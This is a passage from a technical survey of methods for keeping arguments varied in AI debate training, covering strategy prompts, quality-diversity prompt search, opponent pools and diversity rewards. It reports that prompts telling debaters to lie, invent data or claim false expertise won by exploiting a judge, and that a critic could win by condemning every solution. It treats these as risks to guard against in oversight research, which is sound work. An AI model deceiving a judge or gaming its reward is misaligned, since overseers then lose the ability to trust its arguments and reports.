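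Some roles reduce variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, collecting 1,000 proposals for each kind of group. Groups playing early-career researchers with no one in charge had a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields had 4.65. When a senior expert led junior agents, the proposals clustered about as tightly as when no agent had a role. A language model rated the interdisciplinary groups' proposals slightly higher overall than the early-career groups' (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10), but rated the early-career groups' proposals the most workable.

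When all the agents spoke as equals, senior roles gave more variety than junior ones, so Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, not to seniority alone.

Dense communication also made the groups converge early. Going from three agents to seven reduced the Vendi score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups started with more varied ideas when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept criticism going later in the discussion.

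Nobody rewarded these agents for beating one another, so the results do not carry over directly to self-play, but they do suggest how to collect ideas for speeches. Agents working on a shared proposal drift towards what the others have written, while a model told to write a varied list moves away from its earlier items. A trainer who wants several agents to suggest arguments should keep them from seeing one another's work until each has finished.

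A strategy prompt is more direct than a role because it specifies the case to make. It might tell the critic to try the method on a small example, or a QuALITY debater to argue from a character's motive. If a debater makes an argument only 1 per cent of the time, most groups of eight speeches won't contain it. Prompting one speech in each group to use the argument makes it appear in nearly every group, provided the model can write it. This uses an eighth of the samples, some of which go to problems where the strategy doesn't fit. Someone also has to think of the strategy first, and a list written by the model will omit some of the strategies the model already overlooks.

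### Starting from different answers

When debaters choose their own answers, a trainer can also select for variety after sampling. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for cooperative debate among five copies of one model, which vote at the end. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with a set of five that had as many different answers as possible, rather than with five random ones.

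The chance that at least one starting answer was right rose from 79 to 91 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 90 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this gain comes from drawing ten answers instead of five. The average number of distinct answers rose only a little, from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama, so the models often produced few alternatives.

Final accuracy improved less reliably. Varied starts beat ordinary cooperative debate in 15 of 16 comparisons across the two models and eight test sets, but they beat a majority vote without discussion in only 11. Selecting for variety can hurt because it gives rare wrong answers more weight. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, a selection of five contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones. The right answer's share falls from 70 to 40 per cent before the discussion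 begins.

This matters less in a debate before a judge, who does not count votes. In the mathematics runs described earlier, two copies that each submitted a solution often had little to argue about. Sampling ten solutions and picking two with different final answers would have given the judge a real disagreement whenever the ten contained one. This would not help when debaters are assigned their answers, and the trainer would instead have to sort speeches by type of argument and pick different types.

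### A weaker average and a stronger best speech

A prompt for variety makes a debater write speeches that it would not normally choose, and some of them will be worse. Suppose that its usual speeches are much alike, with win rates that average 0.60 and have a standard deviation of 0.02. With the prompt, the average falls to 0.55 but the standard deviation rises to 0.08. If win rates follow a normal distribution and the trainer keeps the best of n speeches, the expected win rate is

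mean + cₙ × standard deviation

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw and about 1.42 for eight.

| Speeches drawn | Best of the similar speeches | Best of the varied speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.618 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.664 |
| 32 | 0.641 | 0.716 |

With one draw, the similar speeches are better; with three, the two sets are level; and with eight, the varied set is ahead by almost four points. The prompt is therefore a poor choice for a debater that gets only one attempt, but it may help a trainer who samples in groups.

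The calculation assumes that the trainer knows each speech's win rate. An estimate from eight yes-or-no votes has a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the spread in either set. Choosing the best of eight speeches using these estimates gives a win rate of about 0.60 for both sets, so the advantage of variety disappears. To benefit from varied speeches, the trainer needs either many votes per speech or a judge that reports a reliable degree of confidence.

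A more serious objection is that the judge is likely to overrate the winning speech. Suppose that 36 per cent of the variance in win rate comes from differences in soundness and the rest from the judge's errors, and that these errors are independent of soundness and average to zero. Soundness then accounts for only 36 per cent of the winner's expected lead over the mean. The best of eight varied speeches wins 66 per cent of the time but would win only 59 per cent before a judge without those errors. For the best of the similar speeches, the figures are 63 and 61 per cent. The prompt therefore raises the best speech's win rate while making that speech less sound.

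With these numbers, variety produces a sounder winner only if soundness explains more than about 59 per cent of the variance. A weak judge may well fall short of that. Arcadia Alignment saw this when it selected proposals by the judge's score alone. Choosing speeches with one judge and checking them with another, or against known answers, would show how much of the gain is real.

No published study seems to have measured variety, win rate and soundness together in judged debate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) comes closest. It evolves strategy prompts through debates on QuALITY.

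*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence from untrained debaters. The researchers recorded four models' positions on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The models won more often when they defended the position they already held. Yet when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for both sides of a question, it rated the ones against the model's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A prompt that makes a debater argue an unfamiliar case may therefore reduce its win rate without making the argument worse. Neither result measures whether the arguments were sound, because subjective questions have no answer key.

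### Whether prompted variety survives training

Prompting can keep a model's output varied through ordinary post-training if the prompt stays in use. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on poems. When the model was asked for one poem at a time, diversity fell from 20.8 per cent after training on example answers to 10.8 per cent after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 per cent throughout, compared with 45.4 per cent for the base model. Preference training had therefore made other poems unlikely under the usual prompt, but the model could still write them.

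A debater that will run without special prompts has to learn to vary its arguments during training. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tried to teach Qwen3-4B this kind of variety on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The model first listed several approaches to a problem, either with probabilities or as branches of a decision tree. It then wrote a solution for each, with the approach as a hidden instruction, and the researchers discarded any solution that mentioned the instruction. They fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions that remained and tested it with the original, plain prompts.

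On hard problems from two other benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 64 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 samples from a decision tree | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 4 samples from a list with probabilities | 1.8% | 7.6% |

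The benefit lasted after the strategy prompts were removed, and single attempts improved as well, so variety did not make the models weaker here. Even models trained only on incorrect solutions from strategy prompts did better than those trained on correct solutions from ordinary prompts. Training on failed speeches would be risky in debate, because they may include unsound arguments that nearly fooled the judge. Gurung and colleagues counted solved problems, so their results are consistent with a wider range of approaches but do not measure that range directly.

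Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it keeps rewarding whatever wins. Gurung and colleagues report that their models were better starting points for it. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) also found that, after the same reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on varied reasoning still outperformed those fine-tuned on similar reasoning. But a model can perform better and still lose variety. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made outputs start with different tokens throughout training. Diversity still declined, as it did with every method tested, but it remained higher than with ordinary sampling. The gain depended on using different openings, since forcing the same one every time gave no more variety than ordinary sampling.

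The choice of prompt for the training update also matters. If a critic writes a small-case test because a strategy prompt asked for it, and training reinforces the speech only under that prompt, the critic may never make the argument without it. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) addressed a similar problem in robot control by starting training with several exploratory instructions and gradually moving to the standard one. Robots trained this way did better under the standard instruction than robots trained with the single best exploratory prompt. Updating the model under both kinds of instruction also gave higher success during training than using either alone.

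None of these experiments had a debate judge, so they don't show whether a judge's rewards would reinforce a prompted argument or train it away again. A trainer can check by sampling each checkpoint with both the plain prompt and the strategy prompts. If an argument disappears only under the plain prompt, the debater can still make it, and a strategy prompt can bring it back into training. If it disappears under both, the trainer will need an earlier checkpoint or a stored example to recover it.

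## Keeping a population of strategies and opponents

Once a debater no longer makes an argument under any prompt, the argument can only come back from something the trainer saved. The trainer can save strategies, such as prompts or sample speeches, and keep the best of each kind even if other kinds win more often. These supply examples of arguments the model no longer makes. The trainer can also save whole debaters and bring them back as opponents, which forces the model to keep practising replies it never needs against its current opponent.

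### The best of each kind

Quality-diversity search sorts solutions into categories and looks for the best in each, whereas most optimisation methods look for one best solution overall. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few features that distinguish solutions, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid of cells. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight, so one cell would hold the fastest tall, light robot found so far.

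The search begins with random solutions. It scores each one, measures its features and puts it in the matching cell, keeping only the highest-scoring solution in each cell. It then picks an occupied cell at random, copies its solution with a random change (a mutation), and scores and measures the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. The search repeats this copying process until it runs out of time or computing power.

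In debate, MAP-Elites could use win rate as the score and argument types as the cells. In an earlier example, a critic's missing-step complaint won 60 per cent of debates and its small-case test won 27 per cent. Ordinary selection would discard the test. MAP-Elites would keep it because small-case tests compete only with one another. A better-written small-case test that won 30 per cent would replace it.

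Mouret and Clune also point out that the path to the best solution may pass through poor ones, and that mutating the solution in one cell sometimes produces a good solution for another. They report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than methods that look only for the best, though they call their data preliminary. Some cells may stay empty, either because no solution fits them or because the search failed to find one.

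A noisy judge causes trouble for this method because the basic algorithm scores each solution only once. Suppose a trainer scores 20 speeches of one type with eight yes-or-no votes each, and every speech has a true win rate of 50 per cent. The best recorded win rate will average about 82 per cent. A new speech with a true win rate of 65 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance of replacing the speech with that lucky score. Rescoring the stored speeches from time to time would correct this, and would also catch speeches that have stopped working because the opponent has changed. But rescoring requires more evaluations, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites already needs many. In debate, each evaluation takes at least one judged debate.

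### Evolving strategy prompts with DebateQD

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* uses a method called DebateQD to apply quality-diversity search to debates on QuALITY. The method evolves prompts and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters debate, judge the debates and write the new prompts.

The search starts with 35 short strategy prompts, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. One rationality prompt tells the debater to use logical deduction, and one deception prompt tells it to invent data. The inept persuasion category is a control in which the search keeps the worst prompts instead of the best.

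In each generation, the prompts play a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which players meet opponents of similar rank and never the same one twice. With 35 prompts, this takes six rounds and about 102 matches, compared with 595 if every prompt met every other. The two prompts in a match debate four times, so that each defends both the right and the wrong answer and speaks both first and second. The judge gives each answer a probability, and these probabilities decide the match. A limit of 150 words per speech reduces the advantage of prompts that produce long-winded speeches.

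The results become Elo ratings, in which prompt i, with rating Rᵢ, should beat prompt j with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The search then removes the lower half of each category. A model reads the surviving prompts and writes replacements, with an instruction to stay within the category. After 20 generations, the search has produced 385 prompts, including the original 35.

For comparison, the researchers had a model write the same number of prompts from a sample of the original ones, with no selection. Excluding the inept category, the evolved prompts had a mean Elo of 544 and the unevolved ones 412. If both sets were on the same scale, the average evolved prompt would beat the average unevolved one about 68 per cent of the time. The average distance between prompt embeddings was 0.366 for the evolved set and 0.296 for the unevolved set.

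These figures are weaker evidence of varied arguments than they appear. The search never drops a category, so it guarantees some variety whatever the judge rewards. The diversity score also measures variety in the prompts, not the speeches. A debater told to be logical and one told to appeal to emotion may quote the same passage to make the same case. The score is also an average pairwise distance, so it can stay high even when the prompts form tight clusters.

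The paper's printed history of one deception population shows a cluster of this kind. The five original prompts tell the debater to lie, invent data, manipulate, exaggerate its qualifications or claim that everyone agrees. By generation 10, four of the five prompts open with nearly the same sentence about establishing unmatched expertise. By generation 20, the protected category still exists, but all five prompts in it use the same strategy, telling the debater to present itself as the leading authority and cite its achievements.

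That strategy would fit equally well in the authority category. MAP-Elites would have measured each new prompt's features and placed it in the matching cell. DebateQD instead gives a new prompt the category of the prompts that inspired it and does not check whether it still belongs there. As a result, prompts in different categories can become similar.

In an example run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, rationality prompts led early on, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. A judge that cannot read the story cannot check a debater's claims of expertise, so the deception prompts may have won by exploiting the judge. The researchers did find a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's Elo and the judge's accuracy when two copies of the prompt debated each other. But that run had only ten questions, and the deliberately inept prompts it included may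 account for much of the correlation. The result does not show that the deception prompts helped the judge. The researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

The paper's main experiment compares prompts selected for persuasion with pairs of prompts selected for helping the judge reach the right answer. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for persuasion in 10 of 12 conditions. The largest difference, 13.94 percentage points, came from a run with only three training questions. Both searches used the same seven categories, so the comparison does not test the value of diversity. Testing that would require a third search with 35 prompts in a single population and the same number of debates. The results may also not hold for models other than Qwen 2.5 or tasks other than reading comprehension.

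A debate trainer could adapt the method by using argument types as categories and having a separate model label the speeches that each prompt produces. An "other" category would leave room for arguments nobody had thought of. The best prompt in each category could then supply some of the speeches in each training group, as with the strategy prompts described earlier.

### How old opponents stop the cycling

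Self-play trains a debater against its current self, so it can lose the ability to beat an earlier version. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, which trains each new version against opponents drawn with equal probability from all earlier versions.

In the circular table from earlier, for example, a quotation beats a claim about motive, a claim about motive beats an attack, and an attack beats a quotation, each 70 per cent of the time. However long pure self-play goes round this circle, each new version beats the previous one 70 per cent of the time.

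Suppose the trainer saves every version, and each new one learns the best reply to the whole pool of saved versions. When two replies are equally good, the new version uses the one its predecessor did not use.

| Versions saved | Quote | Motive | Attack | Best reply to the pool | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Attack | 70% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Motive | 57% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Quote | 53% |
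| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Motive | 52% |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | 11 | Motive | 51% |

The pool approaches the equilibrium of one third each, and a new opponent can gain less and less against it. But each debater, even the thirtieth, still makes only one kind of argument, and an opponent that knew which kind could win 70 per cent of the time. To benefit from the pool's variety, the trainer has to draw a debater from it at random for each debate, or train a single model to imitate the whole mixture.

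In the transitive table, where quoting beats everything else, the pool doesn't change which strategy new versions adopt. Against any mixture of old versions, quoting has a win rate 10 percentage points higher than arguing from motive and 20 points higher than attacking. Every new version therefore quotes, as it would in ordinary self-play, and debates against old versions that attack are mostly wasted. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a transitive game the best strategy is the same whatever the opponent. The choice of opponent affects only the speed of learning, because a debater that nearly always wins learns little from its wins.

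The evidence so far, such as the absence of clear cycles in Kenton and colleagues' runs, suggests that debates before current judges are closer to the transitive case. A pool may still be worth having in case debaters lose practice at refuting lies, as Irving and colleagues foresaw. If the pool includes old versions that lie, the current debater keeps practising.

Training against old opponents cannot restore an argument that the debater never produces, even if that argument is the best reply to the pool. The trainer would then need to add speeches generated by an old version of the debater or with a strategy prompt. Arnesen and colleagues reused speeches from an earlier round as training data, which differs from keeping a pool of opponents because the old debaters did not play again.

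### Checking for circles before building a pool

A trainer can estimate how cyclic a game is from existing checkpoints. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. To separate them, the trainer plays the checkpoints against one another, subtracts 0.5 from every win rate, and averages each checkpoint's results to get its rating. The difference between two checkpoints' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

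For the transitive table, the ratings are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and their differences reproduce every entry. For the circular table, all three ratings are zero, so the whole result is cyclic. When one model plays both proposer and critic, averaging its win rates in the two roles makes the game symmetric.

Five checkpoints make ten pairings. Estimating each win rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence would take about 384 debates per pairing, or 3,840 in total. The mathematics runs described earlier used 512 debates per update, so this check would use about as many debates as seven or eight updates. Remainders of only a few points could be noise.

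Finding no circles is a less reliable result than finding some. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems to lose to everything may belong to a circle that is only partly visible. For example, if some saved debaters quote and the rest argue from motive, quoting looks like the better strategy outright, and the circle appears only when a debater attacks.

### Training replies to a chosen mixture

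Fictitious self-play needs many versions because it gives old, weak strategies as much weight as recent ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called policy-space response oracles, which chooses the mixture of opponents more carefully. A policy is a trained player, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given mixture of opponents.

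The method starts with one policy per player. It plays the saved policies against one another to fill in a table of win rates, then uses the table to compute how often to use each opponent. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against that mixture. The new policy joins the pool, further matches fill in its row of the table, and the cycle repeats. Training against only the latest opponent is a form of self-play, and training against all earlier ones equally is fictitious self-play. The mixture can also be the table's equilibrium, which no saved policy can beat.

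In the circular debate, the pool needs only three versions to reach the equilibrium. The first version quotes, and the best reply is to attack. Attacking beats quoting, so the equilibrium of these two is always to attack, and the best reply to that is to argue from motive. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to use each one third of the time, and no new reply can win more than half the time. Fictitious self-play still left an opponent a small advantage after 30 versions. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a circle like this is also the worst case, because the pool has to contain every strategy in the game.

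This method needs fewer versions, but each reply requires its own training run, and a run that starts from scratch may have to relearn basic skills. The table also grows quickly. Ten proposers and ten critics form 100 pairings. At 384 debates per pairing, that is 38,400 debates, the same number used for 75 updates in the mathematics runs. Adding one more proposer and one more critic requires 21 new pairings. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also built a version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and estimates the mixtures as it goes, without storing the table.

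The researchers tested the method on laser tag, in which two players in a small maze score by hitting each other with light beams. When players from ordinary independent training faced players from another run that differed only in its random seed, their average reward fell by 34 to 72 per cent, depending on the map. With ten levels of response oracles, the drop was 5.5 to 15 per cent. On the one map where the researchers varied the number of levels, five did about as well as ten, so a pool may not have to be large.

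The same comparison would suit debate, since copies of one model may learn habits that only work against each other. A trainer with two runs could pair the proposer from one with the critic from the other. Lanctot and colleagues added up both players' rewards, but that total never changes in a zero-sum debate, so the judge's accuracy and each side's win rate would be more useful measures.

Playing only the top-level policy instead of the full mixture increased the loss on one map from 5.5 to 14.7 per cent. In a simplified form of poker, fictitious self-play eventually became harder to exploit than response oracles, but response oracles won more against weaker fixed opponents. An overseer would want a critic to have both strengths, because it has to exploit a proposer's mistakes without being easy to exploit itself.

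Balduzzi and colleagues went further and tried to make the pool itself more varied. They define effective diversity as

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ · max(φᵢⱼ, 0)

where pᵢ is the share of policy i in the equilibrium mixture and φᵢⱼ is its win rate against policy j minus 0.5. For the circular table, d is about 0.07. For the transitive one it is zero, because quoting is the whole mixture. The measure ignores differences that do not help anyone win. That is sensible in a game, but it gives no credit to a losing argument that happens to be the only refutation of a few false claims.

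Their algorithm increases this diversity by training each policy in the mixture only against those it beats or ties with. Training against the opponents that beat it would push each policy towards another one in the circle. A debater that quotes, for example, would learn to answer attacks by arguing from motive. In two games about dividing limited resources, the algorithm produced stronger populations than ordinary self-play, fictitious self-play or training replies to the equilibrium. When one policy beats all the others, the algorithm reduces to a form of self-play. In one of the two games, keeping every version from ordinary self-play did slightly better than training replies to the equilibrium, so saving checkpoints is a sensible, easy start.

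### AlphaStar's league and its exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the best-known opponent pool. Their system, AlphaStar, learned to play a strategy video game in which no single army is best against all others. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, so the neglected ones look worse and worse. Something similar happens to rare arguments in debate.

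The pool, called the league, had three kinds of player. Main agents were trained to beat everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents, 50 per cent against the whole history of the league, and 15 per cent against past exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Copies of all three joined the pool at intervals. After being copied, main exploiters restarted from a model that imitated human players, and league exploiters sometimes did too.

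The league favoured the old opponents that were hardest to beat, rather than drawing them all equally. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest. Suppose a debater beats 20 old opponents 90 per cent of the time but beats one only 30 per cent of the time. With equal weights, it meets the difficult one in about 5 per cent of debates. With p = 2, it meets that opponent in 71 per cent, which makes a rare but effective counter-strategy harder to ignore.

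AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The researchers measured forgetting by a player's lowest win rate against its own past versions, and found that ordinary self-play produced strong players that forgot more. The league did not make AlphaStar unbeatable, and a professional player said he could still spot weaknesses. The matches against people did not test what an opponent could learn by playing it repeatedly.

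The league also depended on human games for variety. Every agent began by imitating some of the 971,000 recorded games, and the main agents earned extra reward for following strategies sampled from them. A debate exploiter that restarts from the reference model begins with that model's range of arguments, which may be narrow. Restarting from a model trained to imitate human debaters would probably give it a wider range.

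In debate, the trainer could run Buhl and colleagues' suggested check regularly during training and add each new critic to the pool if it beats the frozen proposer. This is riskier than in StarCraft, where fixed rules decide who wins, because a debate's judge can be wrong. In the mathematics runs, an exploiter would probably discover that it can win by condemning every solution, and a pool that favours the hardest opponents would then match the proposer with that critic most of the time. The proposer would learn little from these debates, because it would lose whether its solution was right or wrong.

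A trainer could guard against this by testing exploiters on questions with known answers before deciding which to add to the pool. A critic that wins 80 per cent of debates over wrong solutions and 20 per cent over right ones has found a real weakness in the proposer. A critic that wins 95 per cent over wrong solutions and 80 per cent over right ones has mostly found a weakness in the judge, so the trainer should leave it out of the pool and add its debates to the judge's training data.

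### Pools with language models, and their cost

Recent self-play methods for language models differ in how many earlier versions of the model they keep. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model both write and solve tasks, and keeps no pool of earlier versions. *SPACE* (2025) keeps the model from the previous iteration, which generates responses that the new model learns to tell apart from human ones. Neither method trains debaters, and a single past version would give little protection against cycling.

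*COvolve* (2026) uses response oracles in which a language model generates both policies and the environments that test them. Each new environment must challenge a mixture of saved policies, and each new policy must cope with a mixture of saved environments. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses language models to generate policies. In debate, the equivalent would be a pool of written strategies for a single model, as in DebateQD. Such a pool takes almost no storage and needs no training run for each opponent, but it can only elicit arguments that the model still makes when prompted.

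Saved weights can preserve arguments that no prompt will now draw from the current model. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing agent of which about 55 versions were saved over the course of training. In each training iteration, its opponent was one of these earlier versions with 75 per cent probability, and otherwise came from a fixed set of 20 other players. The sampling favoured recent versions but never excluded the early ones. For a 30-billion-parameter debate model, a full checkpoint takes about 60 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 55 would take 3.3 terabytes. If a debate trainer drew equally from 55 versions, each would appear in about nine of the 512 debates in an update.

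Replacing the current opponent with an old one doesn't increase the number of debates per update, although the trainer has to run two different models. Exploiters require many extra debates. Training ten of them for 50 updates each, at 512 debates per update, takes 256,000 debates, as many as 500 updates of the main debater. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years in total, and created almost 900 players. A debate trainer could begin with saved checkpoints and add exploiters only if the cross-play table shows strategies beating each other in a circle or a newly trained opponent wins easily.

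## Rewarding difference during training

A trainer can also change the reward so that rare arguments become more likely without a special prompt or an old opponent. The options range from a heavier KL penalty to a direct reward for novelty. Only the KL penalty seems to have been used in published debate training. Arnesen and colleagues used one but did not report how its weight affected the range of arguments. The other methods come from work outside debate, where researchers tested them on single models that answered chat prompts, wrote stories or solved mathematics problems, or on self-play in which one model writes problems and another solves them.

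### A heavier penalty or an entropy bonus

A larger KL weight b slows the loss of variety, but it preserves weak arguments along with good ones. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that b can't be set too high, because a high value keeps the model close to a reference model that does the task less well.

In self-play, the penalty also helps with circular payoffs. *GARIP*, a study of two-player zero-sum games, notes that plain gradient updates circle the equilibrium. Penalising distance from a fixed reference model makes the latest model settle, but at the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original one. In the earlier circular table, suppose the reference model quotes 80 per cent of the time, attacks 10 per cent and argues from motive 10 per cent. At b = 0.05, both debaters settle on quoting about 42 per cent of the time, attacking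 43 per cent and arguing from motive 16 per cent. An opponent that always attacks would win 55 per cent of debates against this mixture, compared with 70 per cent against a debater that always quotes.

An entropy bonus pays the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. With weight h, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[R(y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + h · H(π)

As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows, the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, along with a term that favours outputs the reference model finds likely. Adding h strengthens the first part without the second, and the optimum becomes

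π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/(b+h)) · exp(R(y)/(b+h))

The exponent on π_ref is below 1, so the reference model's probabilities have less influence. For the critic with four argument types, the optimal shares are as follows.

| Argument type | Win rate | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.05, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step is missing | 0.60 | 63% | 53% | 44% |
| The formula does not apply | 0.55 | 17% | 24% | 23% |
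| A term is unclear | 0.50 | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| The method fails on a small case | 0.60 | 16% | 13% | 22% |

Doubling the KL penalty makes the small-case test rarer, while an entropy bonus of the same size makes it more common. Each more than doubles the share of the weakest complaint.

Real speeches don't fall neatly into four types. Far more texts are incoherent than coherent, so a large entropy bonus rewards a debater for rambling, while a small one may only vary the wording. Removing the KL penalty to increase variety is also risky. *SAGE* warns that without it a model can exploit flaws in the reward, which in debate means flaws in the judge. Its method keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference distribution to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible.

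### Rewards that make good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues cancel the reference model's preferences directly, with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The trainer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every answer y at or above it gets

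R̄(y) = R(z) + b(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers are equally likely. In the critic example, with b = 0.05 and τ = 0.55, the missing-step complaint is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.60. The small-case test is a quarter as common as the anchor in the reference model, so its reward rises to 0.60 + 0.05 · ln 4, about 0.67. At the optimum, the three arguments that reach the threshold each have a probability of 33 per cent, and the complaint about an unclear term has 2 per cent.

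On the task of answering 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers almost equally often, while nearly all ordinary runs settled on one. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. On a second reward model, not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, and GRPO scored 1.32. MARA's models gave 4.1 or 4.6 functionally distinct answers, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. These counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so the gain in variety could be mostly noise, and a measure based on embeddings showed no gain.

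MARA would need to be adapted for debate because its bonus depends on the probability of the exact text. Two speeches that make the same case can easily differ by 50 in log probability because one is longer or more oddly worded. At b = 0.01, that difference changes the bonus by 0.5, as much as winning half of all debates. A trainer could avoid this by labelling speeches by argument type, estimating each type's share of the reference model's speeches, and using those shares in the formula.

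Sinha and colleagues target the feedback that favours frequent arguments. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each outcome o by its current probability, so training maximises

E[r(o)/p(o)]

The missing-step complaint wins 60 per cent of the time and has a share of 40 per cent, so it scores 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The small-case test has the same win rate but a share of 10 per cent, so it scores 6. The higher score makes up for the test being used less often. Training settles when every outcome has the same score, which happens when probabilities are proportional to rewards. The four arguments would then have shares of 27, 24, 22 and 27 per cent. A KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the model stays to the reference.

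With proportional shares, weak arguments stay fairly common. An argument that wins 20 per cent of debates would be used a third as often as one that wins 60 per cent. Dividing by a small probability also magnifies noise, because a lucky verdict for an argument with a 1 per cent share is given 100 times the weight.

### Preference pairs that favour rare answers

Standard preference training contrasts the best response in a pool with the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which pair the trainer picks. It samples N responses, scores them, and forms a high group and a low group using a margin ρ, a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. If eight speeches score between 0.30 and 0.70 and ρ is 25 per cent, the high group starts at 0.60 and the low group ends at 0.40. DivPO prefers the most unusual speech in the high group, y_c, to the most ordinary one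 in the low group, y_r, and minimises the usual DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

When ρ is zero, this is ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that another language model picks it out as different.

When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random characters, it named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. They measured diversity as the share of unique names, cities and occupations in 10,000 outputs. By this measure, the characters were up to 45.6 per cent more diverse after DivPO than after DPO that sampled fresh responses during training. However, one version of DivPO selected training pairs by word frequency, which is nearly what the test measured. On a second task, listing five keywords for a story, diversity rose by 74.6 per cent with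 similar win rates.

DivPO fits debate training fairly well, since Arnesen and colleagues already trained on pairs of speeches. But they drew only two speeches per turn, which gives DivPO only one pair to choose from. Drawing eight would mean playing out eight branches per turn instead of two. DivPO's loss also ignores how much better the preferred speech did, and Arnesen and colleagues got stronger debaters by keeping that margin. A trainer could choose pairs with DivPO and train on them with Arnesen and colleagues' graded target.

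### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, bring the comparison into reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of responses to one prompt, and a trained classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each response then earns

r_DARLING(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) × (share of the other responses that differ from yᵢ)

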